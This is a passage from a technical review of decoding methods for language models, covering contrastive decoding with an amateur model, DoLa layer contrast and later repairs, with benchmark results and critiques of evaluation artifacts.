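Li and colleagues found a real case like C. In one context, the expert assigned the token "NetMessage" a probability of about 3 in a billion, but the amateur assigned it a probability tens of thousands of times lower, which gave it the highest contrast of any token. When they removed the mask, the score on MAUVE, a standard measure of similarity to human text where 1 is best, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

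The mask also prevents errors when the next token is obvious. After "unic", both models give about 99% to the token that completes "unicorn", so its ratio is close to 1 and a worse token could easily have a higher one. At α = 0.1, the mask removes every token with less than a tenth of the probability of the expert's top token. If the expert gives one token more than about 91%, the mask removes all the others, so the amateur can affect the output only when the expert is less certain.

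Human raters preferred contrastive decoding 2.6 times as often as top-p sampling for coherence and 1.4 times as often for fluency. Part of this advantage may come from the search, since Li and colleagues used beam search with five beams while top-p draws at random. When they sampled from the contrastive scores instead, using GPT-2 XL as the expert, similarity to human text fell to 0.85, slightly below top-p sampling's 0.87, but the advantage in coherence remained. On summarisation, contrastive decoding with a small amateur produced worse output than ordinary beam search.

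### Results on reasoning tests

O'Brien and Lewis applied the method to LLaMA, a family of base models that Meta released in 2023. Their amateur had 1.5 billion weights (1.5B) and was trained on the same data as the experts. The prompts for the mathematics tests contained eight worked examples, so the models wrote out their reasoning with or without the contrast. Getting the model to show its working accounted for much of the gain from chain-of-thought decoding, but it could not explain any gain here.

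All the scores below come from GSM8K, with greedy selection of the top token:

| Expert | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.7% | 11.5% | 13.6% | 11.0% |
| LLaMA-13B | 17.0% | 21.0% | 22.9% | 20.4% |
| LLaMA-30B | 35.2% | 40.0% | 43.4% | 42.0% |
| LLaMA-65B | 51.0% | 57.7% | 56.8% | 44.6% |

With the subtraction strength β set to 0.5, every expert improved, and the 65B model gained 5.8 points. At β = 1, the 65B model lost 6.4 points, so β needs to be chosen carefully.

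Results on other mathematics tests were mixed. With the 65B expert, accuracy rose by 3.6 and 4.7 points on two sets of word problems and fell by 1.3 points on a third. On the competition problems in MATH, it barely changed, from 10.6% without the contrast to 10.3% with it. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the contrast amplifies skills the expert has learned better than the amateur, and so cannot help with problems far beyond the expert's ability.

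The method can also rank given answers. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending for a short description, LLaMA-65B rose from 84.2% to 87.4% at β = 0.5 and to 88.0% at β = 1. Scores on most of the seven other multiple-choice tests changed little. Averaging all eight gives 72.4% without the contrast and 73.5% at β = 0.5, although the paper prints the second average as 74.9%.

Contrastive decoding lowered some scores. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the 7B, 13B and 30B experts lost between 1.9 and 3.6 points, and the 65B expert lost 0.4. Scores also dropped by about two points on two tests of factual recall without written reasoning, for instance from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA. On GSM8K, contrastive decoding no longer gave a consistent improvement when O'Brien and Lewis removed the written reasoning from the examples in the prompt.

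### What changed in the answers

O'Brien and Lewis sorted the errors on 100 GSM8K questions by hand. With contrastive decoding, arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8, while missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings of the question from 24 to 21. The total number of wrong answers fell only from 54 to 52, and these shifts are too small to prove much. The method also did not improve calculation in a larger test of bare multiplications and subtractions, where the 65B expert scored 58.4% without the contrast and 57.6% with it.

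A comparison of 26,000 sampled solutions gives stronger evidence about copying. The contrastive solutions repeated fewer tokens from the question than the ordinary ones did. The two sets were almost the same length and followed the expected format about as often, which rules out longer working or better formatting as the cause of the gain. Restating the question is easy enough that a small model can do it nearly as well as a large one, so penalizing the amateur's predictions plausibly discourages it. The comparison doesn't show whether less copying causes better reasoning.

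The rise from 51.0% to 56.8% under greedy decoding must come from the subtraction, because the expert's top token always passes the mask and the mask alone would therefore change nothing. Under random sampling, the mask might improve results by itself, because it removes unlikely tokens that can cause errors when drawn. Min-p sampling, covered below, uses the same masking rule without the subtraction.

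O'Brien and Lewis tested the mask on its own with random sampling. It made single sampled answers more accurate because it brought sampling closer to greedy decoding, but it did not improve a majority vote over many answers. The full method raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 20 answers from 68.0% to 74.0%.

A plain vote among answers from the expert alone scores more than 11 points higher than a single contrastive answer. The vote takes about 20 times as much computation as one answer, whereas the 1.5B amateur adds only about 3%.

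### How much depends on the amateur

O'Brien and Lewis got very different results when they kept the 65B expert and changed the amateur. A fully trained LLaMA-7B lowered the GSM8K score to 49.9%. Earlier versions of the same 7B model, saved 10% and 23% of the way through training, raised it to 57.0% and 56.8%. Size alone doesn't determine whether an amateur helps. The fully trained 7B model probably shares too many of the expert's useful behaviours, which the subtraction penalises.

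Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) found a larger loss in *DoLa*, where they tested contrastive decoding as a baseline for their own method of contrasting layers within one model. With LLaMA-7B as the amateur, the 65B expert's score fell from 51.2% to 44.0%, and the 13B expert's fell from 16.7% to 9.1%. O'Brien and Lewis measured a loss of only 1.1 points with the same amateur. Chuang, Xie and colleagues cite Li and colleagues' version of the method, which subtracts the amateur at full strength, and this may explain the difference.

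Chuang and colleagues then tried other amateurs, down to 1.3B, from two families related to LLaMA. The best of them, notably a 1.3B model, gave every expert a higher score than LLaMA-7B had, but most lowered the 65B expert's score further, to between 38.8% and 41.8%. Only the 33B expert ever beat its baseline score without contrast, by about one point. The 65B expert reached at most about 47%, still below its baseline. The small models did not share the expert's training history, so this is not an exact replication, which would need the 1.5B amateur from the original experiments. That model's weights are not public.

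*Distillation Contrastive Decoding* (Phan, Tran and Phan, 2024) reports a more favourable result for ordinary contrastive decoding on Llama 2, the next generation of the family, where the 13B expert's GSM8K score rose from 29.4% to 32.8%. The paper mainly proposes a way to do without a separate amateur, since some families, such as Mistral's at the time, had no smaller model with the same vocabulary. The method instead uses a copy of the expert, damaged by randomly switching off parts of its attention mechanism, which carries information between tokens. This copy also receives worked examples with faulty reasoning, while the intact expert receives correct ones. Mistral-7B's score rose from 42.2% to 49.0%.

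Bad examples helped less when the amateur was an undamaged model. When O'Brien and Lewis used the 65B expert as its own amateur, giving the amateur a prompt with incorrect solutions, the expert's score rose by only one point. The incorrect solutions did little to weaken the model, which still scored 41.3% on its own with them, compared with 13.5% when the prompt contained no reasoning.

*LightReasoner* (2025) gives further evidence that the amateur must lack the target skill, though it uses the contrast to choose training material rather than to decode. Pairing a 1.5B mathematics model with a general model of the same size produced an average gain of 12.1%. When the amateur was better at mathematics than the expert, the gain disappeared or became a loss.

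### Extrapolating to a larger model

Li and colleagues explain the method as the removal of bad habits. Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, read it instead as a forecast of what a much larger model would predict. Rearranging O'Brien and Lewis's formula shows why:

s(v) = e(v) + β × (e(v) − a(v))

The term in brackets is the change in a token's logit from the small model to the large one, and the formula continues that change by a further fraction β. Chang and colleagues prove that if every logit follows a straight line as the logarithm of model size increases, the result equals the logit of a hypothetical larger model, apart from a change of temperature in their notation. With N for the number of weights, their formula for its size becomes:

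N = N_E × (N_E / N_A)^β

For a 65B expert, a 1.5B amateur and β = 0.5, this gives about 430 billion weights. PaLM-540B, a Google model of roughly that size, scored 56.5% on GSM8K, close to the 56.8% from contrastive decoding. But PaLM belongs to a different model family and was trained on different data, so the match may be a coincidence.

On this reading, the two models should come from the same family because the subtraction amplifies any difference in their training text along with the difference in size. A wide gap in size also helps, because a line can be estimated more accurately from points that are far apart.

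But extrapolation alone doesn't explain why the 7B amateur does harm. At β = 0.5 the formula still gives a hypothetical model of about 200 billion weights, which should beat the expert. The straight-line assumption must fail for many tokens, and Chang and colleagues identify one way it does.

They call this failure "obvious blindness". In their example the clues point to bees, and both models give that answer a high probability. The expert also gives some probability to "invertebrates", but the amateur gives it very little. The subtraction extends this steep rise from amateur to expert too far and ranks "invertebrates" first. In the toy example above, B likewise overtakes A even though both models rate A highly. This may partly explain why contrastive decoding scores lower on factual recall, where the obvious answer is often correct. The mask does not prevent this when the wrong token is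 as probable as B.

Chang and colleagues' method uses models of intermediate sizes to fit a curve that levels off, and trains the amateur so that the subtraction approximates the value at which the curve levels off. On CommonsenseQA, the expert, Pythia-6.9B, scored 65.8% alone, 67.1% with contrastive decoding and 68.5% with the new method. Pythia-12B scored 66.0%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, both methods improved on the expert by less than a point, while Pythia-12B scored 2.7 points higher than the expert. These scores somewhat overstate how well both methods work, because Chang and colleagues report results at the best subtraction strength for each test and kept only questions whose correct answer was among the model's 20 most probable tokens.

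### When the gain comes from a side effect

Models that process images and text often use a related method, in which the amateur is the same model given a corrupted image or prompt. The method is meant to stop the model from reporting objects that are not in the picture. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) traced most of the apparent improvement to two side effects.

One is the mask. Yin and colleagues describe a model that assigns 91.2% to the correct answer "no" and 8.8% to "yes", so sampling gives the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The mask's threshold is 9.12%, a tenth of the top probability. It therefore removes "yes", and the model always answers "no", as it would under greedy decoding. On one set of questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 83.8% with plain sampling and 85.4% with the mask alone, while three contrastive methods scored between 84.9% and 86.6%. On two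 harder sets, the mask alone came within 0.1 points of the best of the three.

The other side effect is a general shift towards "yes". On a benchmark where half of the correct answers were "yes", greedy decoding answered "yes" only 39.2% of the time. Contrasting with a noisy image raised that share to 46.4% and increased accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. A crude rule that answered "yes" whenever the two options were nearly tied reached 89.6% accuracy. On questions where the model already answered "yes" too often, the contrastive method reduced accuracy by almost three points.

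Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the criticism to image captions. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 31.2% of sampled captions mentioned an object not in the image. Two contrastive methods reduced this to 28.8% and 29.6%, but the mask alone reduced it to 23.5% and greedy decoding to 22.8%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they replaced the contrast with random noise of a similar size, which did about as well as one contrastive method and clearly better than the other.

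The mask cannot explain O'Brien and Lewis's main results, which compare greedy decoding with and without the contrast. Their majority-vote test also suggests that the mask is not the explanation. However, they did not run a random-noise control, which would show whether the amateur's particular predictions matter or whether any disturbance of the expert's close decisions would have the same effect.

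A one-way shift can occur in text models too. The prompt that Chuang and colleagues used for TruthfulQA allows the reply "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but uninformative. With a 7B amateur, LLaMA-33B gave this reply to 62.7% of questions, up from 38.1%. Its truthfulness score rose from 62.5% to 81.5%, mainly because it answered fewer questions. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the 33B model follows the prompt's instructions better than the 7B model does, so subtracting the 7B model's predictions amplified the reply that the prompt offered.

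### What "unchanged weights" means with two models

Contrastive decoding leaves the expert's weights unchanged, but the answer also depends on the amateur's weights. The amateur's probabilities indicate which of the expert's candidates are easy continuations that a much weaker model would also produce. The expert's next-token distribution doesn't contain that information. The amateur seldom supplies a correct answer that the expert lacks.

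The mask limits the amateur's influence on the output. With α = 0.1, every chosen token is at least a tenth as probable under the expert as the expert's top choice at that step, so ordinary sampling from the expert could have produced the same text. The limit applies to each token separately, so an answer with ten tokens right at the threshold is ten billion times less probable than it would be if each had been as probable as the top choice.

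On GSM8K, the expert alone scores 68.0% by majority vote, meaning that the correct answer was the most common of 20 ordinary samples on that share of questions. The 5.8 points that contrastive decoding adds to the greedy score could therefore consist entirely of answers that standard sampling often finds, so they are weak evidence of a latent capability in this report's strict sense. The rise in the majority-vote score from 68.0% to 74.0% is more interesting, because it means that the subtraction made the correct answer the most common one on some questions where it previously was not. How rare those answers were under ordinary sampling is unknown.

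Phan and colleagues' results suggest that contrastive decoding can improve performance without a second trained model, because their amateur is a damaged copy of the expert. The method still uses outside information, since OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the faulty examples for the amateur and the researchers chose the type and amount of damage.

Contrastive decoding amplifies whatever distinguishes one model from the other, which may be a reasoning skill, a habit or a memorised passage. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) uses an instruction-tuned model as the expert and the same model before instruction tuning as the amateur. The subtraction emphasises the ability to follow instructions, and the resulting text serves as training data for other models. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) contrasts a model trained on a narrow set of documents with its original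 version, and recovers facts from those documents word for word.

### Using the contrast to shorten reasoning

The original results came from base models that often failed at school arithmetic. Reasoning models solve such problems easily but write at great length, and a contrast can be used to shorten their output. Luo and Chen's DoubtLess, described earlier, steers a larger model using the contrast between a small model's predictions under a brief instruction and under a thorough one, rather than between a strong and a weak model.

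The small model can have a large influence on each token. At the paper's settings (a strength of 5 and a temperature of 0.6), the method divides the small model's probability for a token under the brief instruction by its probability under the thorough one, and raises this ratio to the power 5/0.6, or about 8.3. It multiplies the token's probability by the result and then rescales. A token that the small model finds 20% more probable under the brief instruction is therefore multiplied by about 4.6 before rescaling. To limit the damage from errors, the large model keeps its own logit for the token that ends the reasoning and writes the final answer without contrast.

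The two instructions lead to different predictions mainly after the reasoning has reached an answer. Until then, both make continuing the derivation likely. Afterwards, the thorough instruction raises the probability of words that start another check, such as "But" and "maybe". Between 65% and 89% of the tokens that DoubtLess removed came after the correct answer first appeared, which explains how the reasoning could become much shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. A small model can apparently detect the start of another check even in a problem it could not solve.

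Prompting a model to be brief is also a strong baseline, as prompting was for chain-of-thought decoding. On most of the benchmarks, telling Qwen3-32B directly to be brief shortened its reasoning nearly as much as DoubtLess did. With EXAONE-4.0-32B and Granite-4.2-30B, the prompt removed only 8% and 14% of the reasoning on two mathematics competitions, while DoubtLess removed 25% and 40%.

Running a second model also takes time, which some recent work aims to reduce. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026), a small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the system applies the contrast only when it checks them. The paper's main pair is Llama-3.1-8B as the expert and Llama-3.2-1B as the amateur. Training the drafting model to anticipate the contrast was not consistently better than training it to imitate the expert alone.

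## Subtracting an earlier layer's predictions: DoLa

Chuang and colleagues proposed DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", in 2023 to reduce factual errors. Unlike contrastive decoding, which compares two models, DoLa compares a single model's final prediction with one read from an earlier layer. It favours the tokens whose probability has grown most between the two. Because DoLa uses no other model or outside source, a reliable gain in factual accuracy would be good evidence that the model already held the right answers.

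### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For each position in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds an update to it. After the last layer, an output matrix W turns the hidden state into one logit for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

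A researcher can also apply the output matrix earlier. Because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, the list has the same length throughout and its contents change gradually. With h(j) for the hidden state after layer j, the reading is:

q_j = softmax(W × h(j))

This technique, called the logit lens, gives the next-token distribution that the model would produce if it stopped at layer j. Training normally optimizes only the final layer's predictions, so a middle layer's predictions may be poor even when the layer holds useful information in some other form.

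Chuang and colleagues extracted next-token predictions from the layers of LLaMA-7B, a 32-layer model, as it named the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The predictions barely changed after the middle layers for words such as "was" and "the" and for words copied from the question, but they were still changing in the last few layers for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986". They then tested a dataset with labelled names. For 76% of ordinary tokens, the prediction that differed most from the final one came from layer 0, before any processing. This was true for only 36% of tokens in names, and for more than half of them the most different prediction came from a much higher layer.

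They took this as a sign that the upper layers add factual knowledge. The finding shows that predictions of names settle late, but a false name could settle as late as a true one.

### Choosing a layer and scoring the tokens

At every step, DoLa picks the candidate layer whose distribution differs most from the last layer's. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For distributions P and Q with average A = (P + Q)/2, it is:

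JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(v) ln(P(v)/A(v)) + ½ Σ Q(v) ln(Q(v)/A(v))

The result is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions that share no tokens. DoLa then scores each token by the logarithm of its growth:

s(v) = ln(q_last(v) / q_early(v))

DoLa first removes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability in the last layer, the same mask as in two-model contrast. A softmax over the remaining tokens' scores then gives the new probabilities. In Chuang and colleagues' tests, DoLa made decoding only 1% to 8% slower.

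Suppose the question is the capital of Washington State, and the last layer gives Seattle 0.45 and Olympia, the correct answer, 0.40. The mask removes everything else. The table shows two possible early layers, A and B:

| Token | Last layer | Layer A | Growth from A | Layer B | Growth from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.125 | 0.01 | 45 |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.01 | 40 |

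The new probabilities are proportional to the growth factors. Contrasting with layer A gives Olympia 8/9.125, or 88%. Contrasting with layer B leaves Seattle ahead with 45/85, or 53%, the same share it would have if the mask removed the other tokens and no layer were contrasted. Olympia comes out ahead only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than Seattle's, so DoLa works when the probabilities of true answers rise later than those of false ones.

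DoLa chooses the candidate layer whose predictions diverge most from the last layer's, whether or not they show that pattern. If all other tokens count as a single outcome, the divergence is 0.14 for layer A and 0.42 for layer B. B's divergence is larger no matter how the remaining probability is spread among those tokens. If both layers were candidates, DoLa would therefore choose B, even though B cannot help.

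### The original results

Chuang and colleagues tested four LLaMA base models. They divided each model's layers into two to four blocks, considered only even-numbered layers, and used validation questions to choose one block for each benchmark. The top block worked best for TruthfulQA in every model. The bottom block worked best for GSM8K and for FACTOR, which tests whether a model can pick the accurate continuation of a passage. They suggest that the difference arises because short answers consist mostly of key facts, while longer texts contain many words that need no contrast with the upper layers. Choosing among so few blocks gives the method little information about the answers, but the method still needs some labelled questions for each kind of task.

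In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the model assigns a score to each of several given answers. MC1 is the share of questions on which the single best answer scores highest. MC2 is the share of the total probability that goes to true answers. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. Each cell in the table gives the ordinary score and then the score with DoLa, in per cent.

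| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, Wikipedia | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 58.6 → 62.2 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 62.6 → 66.2 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 69.5 → 70.3 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 72.2 → 72.4 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

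On TruthfulQA, MC2 rose by 13 to 23 points in every model, while MC1 rose clearly only in the smallest. Chuang and colleagues attribute the difference to MC1 fluctuating more because it counts only the top answer, but much of the gap turned out to have another cause, described below.

DoLa also raised the share of free-form TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative, by 12 to 17 percentage points. LLaMA-7B improved because its answers became more truthful, with the share of true answers rising from 30.4% to 42.1%. LLaMA-33B's truthfulness fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, but its combined score still rose from 31.7% to 49.1% because it replied "I have no comment" to only 8.2% of questions instead of 38.1%. With DoLa, it correctly dated the signing of the Declaration of Independence to 2 August 1776 rather than 4 July. Asked about the effects of red shoes, it declined to comment under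 ordinary decoding but claimed with DoLa that they make it harder to hide.

Picking the contrasting layer at random lowered LLaMA-13B's score on the news half of FACTOR from 61.1% to 53.8%, so the choice of layer matters. Choosing the layer separately for each token matters less. On TruthfulQA, LLaMA-7B had a higher MC2 score when always contrasting with layer 30 (68.3%) than when choosing a layer for each token (63.8%). Choosing for each token usually did better on the reasoning tests.

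Outside the LLaMA family, the results varied. DoLa raised the share of answers from MosaicML's MPT-7B that were both true and informative from 26.6% to 46.0%, but the model did no better on GSM8K. GPT-2 Medium, a much smaller and older model, fell from 41.0% to 22.2% on FACTOR's news questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues suspect that small models store too few facts for their layers to differ usefully.

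### The repetition penalty

DoLa tends to repeat earlier sentences, especially in long chains of thought. Chuang and colleagues therefore added a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. On StrategyQA and GSM8K, the penalty improved DoLa's results but worsened those of ordinary decoding.

The penalty alone therefore can't explain the gains on those two tests. But the fair comparison is between DoLa with the penalty and ordinary decoding without it. The main results seem to be based on that comparison, since the GSM8K baseline of 51.2% for LLaMA-65B almost matches the 51.0% that O'Brien and Lewis measured with plain greedy decoding. The reported gain comes from the contrast and the penalty together.

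The penalty does not affect the multiple-choice scores, because the model generates nothing there. Its effect on the free-form TruthfulQA results is less clear, because the prompt contains the phrase "I have no comment". A penalty that also counts the prompt's tokens would discourage that reply even without any contrast between layers.

### A scoring step that rewarded length

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) traced much of the TruthfulQA gain to the way the original paper scored answers. Evaluators normally score a given answer by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. These are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total or leaves it unchanged. For this one test, Chuang and colleagues skipped the final softmax and added up the raw log ratios instead. Da Silva and colleagues found that these values were positive, so each extra token raised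 the total. If each token added one point, a 12-token answer would beat a 6-token answer regardless of content. On several questions the true answer was also the longest, and the model received credit for choosing it.

Chuang and colleagues had disclosed in an appendix that they omitted the softmax, and wrote that this improved the scores. Restoring it lowers their own MC2 score for LLaMA-7B from 63.8% to 52.2% and halves the gain.

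Da Silva and colleagues then reproduced the full gain without contrasting any layers. They shifted the model's ordinary final logits so that all were positive, added 20 to each because that value gave the largest improvement, and again skipped the softmax. The constant contains no information about any question, and a softmax would cancel it out.

| Scoring method, LLaMA-7B | MC1 | MC2 |
|---|---|---|
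| Ordinary log-probabilities | 25.7% | 40.6% |
| DoLa without softmax | 31.6% | 61.8% |
| DoLa with softmax | 31.8% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary logits plus 20, no softmax | 31.8% | 61.5% |

The same trick raised Mistral-7B's MC2 from 48.1% to 64.3%, although correctly scored DoLa did nothing for that model.

LLaMA-7B still gains in MC1 after the correction, but only without the mask. With the mask at its usual setting of a tenth, MC1 is 25.5%, no better than ordinary scoring. The mask lowers scores here because the evaluator scores answers that people wrote, and a single token to which the model gives a low probability is enough to ruin an answer's score. Chuang and colleagues state that they set the mask to a tenth, but their softmax-corrected scores (31.9% and 52.2%) nearly equal Da Silva and colleagues' scores without it, so they may have left it off too. The mask is much harder to do without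 when generating text, as Li and colleagues found with two-model contrast.

### Almost no gain on newer models

Da Silva and colleagues applied the corrected scoring to ten models from seven families. They tried four blocks of layers and six mask settings and reported the best result for each model, a choice that favours DoLa. The table gives scores in per cent without and with DoLa. Its last column covers FACTOR's news questions.

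| Model | MC1 | MC2 | FACTOR, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 26 → 32 | 41 → 52 | 58 → 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 37 → 52 | 51 → 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 43 → 44 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 54 → 54 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 49 → 49 | 76 → 76 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 56 → 56 | 85 → 86 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 48 → 48 | 76 → 76 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 67 → 67 |
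| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 58 → 51 | 69 → 68 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 63 → 46 | 82 → 82 |

Only LLaMA 7B improved by more than a point on both benchmarks. Pythia gained on TruthfulQA and lost on FACTOR, and the other eight models gained at most a point on any measure. The loss for Qwen 2 7B is uncertain because another table in the paper gives it lower baselines, which would turn its loss on TruthfulQA into a small gain.

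To find out why, Da Silva and colleagues read out every layer on TruthfulQA questions and tracked the probabilities of true and false answers. Both stayed low through most of the model and then rose sharply at the same layer. This matches layer B in the Washington example, where the early layer provides no information about either city. The curves alone aren't conclusive, because DoLa depends on ratios, and probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0001 look alike on such a plot. But the benchmark scores support the same conclusion.

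It remains unclear why the first LLaMA models behave differently. Da Silva and colleagues suspected the second stage of training that many newer models go through. But OLMo's published intermediate versions show the joint late rise after only 100 billion tokens, very early in training. Differences in architecture showed no pattern either. Da Silva and colleagues also speculated that the quantity of training text may matter. Pythia and LLaMA 7B, the two models with clear TruthfulQA gains, were trained on 300 billion and one trillion tokens, fewer than any other model in the comparison with a published count. This is consistent with their speculation, but the models differ in many other ways.

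### Confident errors

A model's most harmful errors are the ones it makes with near certainty, because a user or a filter has no warning. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) studied wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, tuning multiplied the number of these errors by 10 to 35. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768 on about 22,000 factual questions.

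They tried 24 settings of a layer contrast on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, and counted a setting as usable only if it kept at least 97% of the correct answers. The best usable settings corrected only two to four more answers than they spoiled. With Qwen3-8B, a mild contrast with layer 24 corrected four errors and spoiled nothing. With Mistral-7B, a stronger contrast with layer 20 corrected 22 errors but spoiled 16 correct answers, too many to be usable. The worst of the eight settings they report spoiled 99% of the correct answers.

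Huang and colleagues used a variant of DoLa. They subtracted a fraction of a fixed layer's logits from the final logits, whereas DoLa subtracts log-probabilities at full strength and chooses the layer at each step. The original method would probably have done no better on errors like these, because its mask prevents any change to a token with a probability above about 0.91. In an answer that averages 0.95 per token, DoLa is likely to be unable to change most tokens.

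In a larger comparison on four instruction-tuned models, the contrast removed between 2.2% and 6.2% of confident errors, counting refusals to answer as removals. A control run with ordinary greedy decoding also removed 0.5% to 3.7%. On Llama-3.1-8B the rates were almost equal, at 3.4% with the contrast and 3.2% in the control. On Qwen3-8B the contrast removed 5.7% of confident errors but spoiled nearly a fifth of the correct answers.

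For many of these questions, the model may have no hidden answer to recover. Huang and colleagues measured the rank of the correct first token when a model was confidently wrong. On TriviaQA, which asks about fairly well-known facts, the median rank was 5 or 6. On PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, the median was 16 in Qwen3-8B and 42 in Mistral-7B.

The middle layers do carry some information about truth, though. Huang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Mistral-7B's hidden states to tell confident correct answers from confident errors. From layer 16 upwards, given one of each, it would rate the correct answer higher about 75% to 81% of the time. The classifier needs labelled examples, and it can flag an answer as doubtful but not correct it. A hidden state can evidently contain a sign that an answer is wrong without containing the right answer in a form the output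 matrix can decode.

### Attempts to repair the method

Several researchers accept that DoLa's contrast is often weak but think that a model's layers can supply a better one. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *PruneCD*, measured the weakness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 1,000 TriviaQA prompts, DoLa's early-layer distribution had an average entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, of 11.75. The maximum for that model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is 11.76, so the early layer gave nearly all tokens about the same probability. Subtracting its predictions therefore shifts every token's score by almost the same amount, which barely changes the output probabilities. On average, fewer than one of the early layer's 25 most probable tokens was also in the final layer's top 25.

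Yu and colleagues also found that, on TruthfulQA, DoLa consistently selected the lowest layer in whichever block they allowed, layer 0 or layer 16. This is expected from the Washington example, since a layer that has not yet formed a prediction usually differs most from the final layer.

Their alternative, PruneCD, runs the model a second time with a few layers skipped and subtracts this damaged version's log-probabilities from the full model's. To choose which layers to skip, they removed one at a time and picked those whose removal most reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA. The damaged model still makes definite predictions, and on average 15.5 of its top 25 tokens were also in the full model's top 25. PruneCD is therefore closer to Phan and colleagues' contrastive decoding with a damaged copy than to DoLa.

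The comparison below uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with every method's settings tuned for each benchmark. Cross-layer entropy, a 2025 method by Jialiang Wu and colleagues, favours tokens whose probability rises sharply across the layers. Its code was not public, so Yu and colleagues implemented it themselves.

| Method | TruthfulQA MC1 | TriviaQA | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 38.6% | 67.0% | 75.4% | 77.2% |
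| DoLa | 38.7% | 67.3% | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| Cross-layer entropy | 40.0% | 67.1% | 75.3% | 77.6% |
| PruneCD | 42.8% | 67.5% | 76.6% | 81.4% |

PruneCD led throughout and also beat greedy decoding on GSM8K by three to five points in two smaller Llama models and by 2.6 points in Mistral-7B. The gains mostly remained when one setting was used for every task. PruneCD still raised GSM8K scores by 4.3, 3.5 and 2.1 points in the three Llama models, while DoLa lowered them in the two smaller ones. Cross-layer entropy was less dependable, gaining 1.4 points on MC1 in the largest model but losing 4.2 points on GSM8K in the 3B model.

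PruneCD is meant to bring out facts, but it improved factual recall on TriviaQA by only half a point and arithmetic by much more. Its TruthfulQA scores are harder to interpret because the same benchmark was used to choose the layers. The share of free-form answers judged both true and informative rose from 37.3% to 79.0%. Yu and colleagues explain that the model often wrote "I have no comment" and then gave a reason, which the automatic judges counted as both truthful and informative.

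*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, July 2026) keeps DoLa's contrast and changes only how the earlier layer is chosen. Its selection rules are based on attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token influences the current position. One rule picks the layer whose attention differs most from the last layer's, another picks the layer with the most widely spread attention, and another picks the layer with the most concentrated attention.

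The concentrated-attention rule had the clearest effect in LLaMA-7B. On TruthfulQA, DoLa chose layer 16 more than 80% of the time, while this rule spread its choices over layers 22 to 30. MC2 rose from DoLa's 56.5% to 62.8%, but MC1 fell from 34.6% to 33.4%. In Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, all the rules scored within about a point of DoLa. Using only one part of the attention mechanism, head 6, did better still in LLaMA-7B. That head ranked first in three of five random sets of 100 questions, but Sakai and colleagues found and tested it on the same benchmark.

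Sakai and colleagues also seem to contradict Da Silva and colleagues, reporting that DoLa raised Mistral-7B's MC2 from 48.0% to 56.3% where Da Silva and colleagues found no change. Sakai and colleagues followed the original evaluation procedure, so their scores may again include the reward for length. Their FACTOR results are more informative because the original paper skipped the softmax only for TruthfulQA. On FACTOR's news questions, Mistral-7B again gained nothing from DoLa, but on the Wikipedia questions, which Da Silva and colleagues did not test, its score rose from 60.6% to 64.6%. The attention rules scored about the same there, at 64.4% to 64.5%. With LLaMA-65B, DoLa and all three attention rules scored below ordinary decoding on the Wikipedia questions.

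## Cutting off unlikely tokens: min-p sampling

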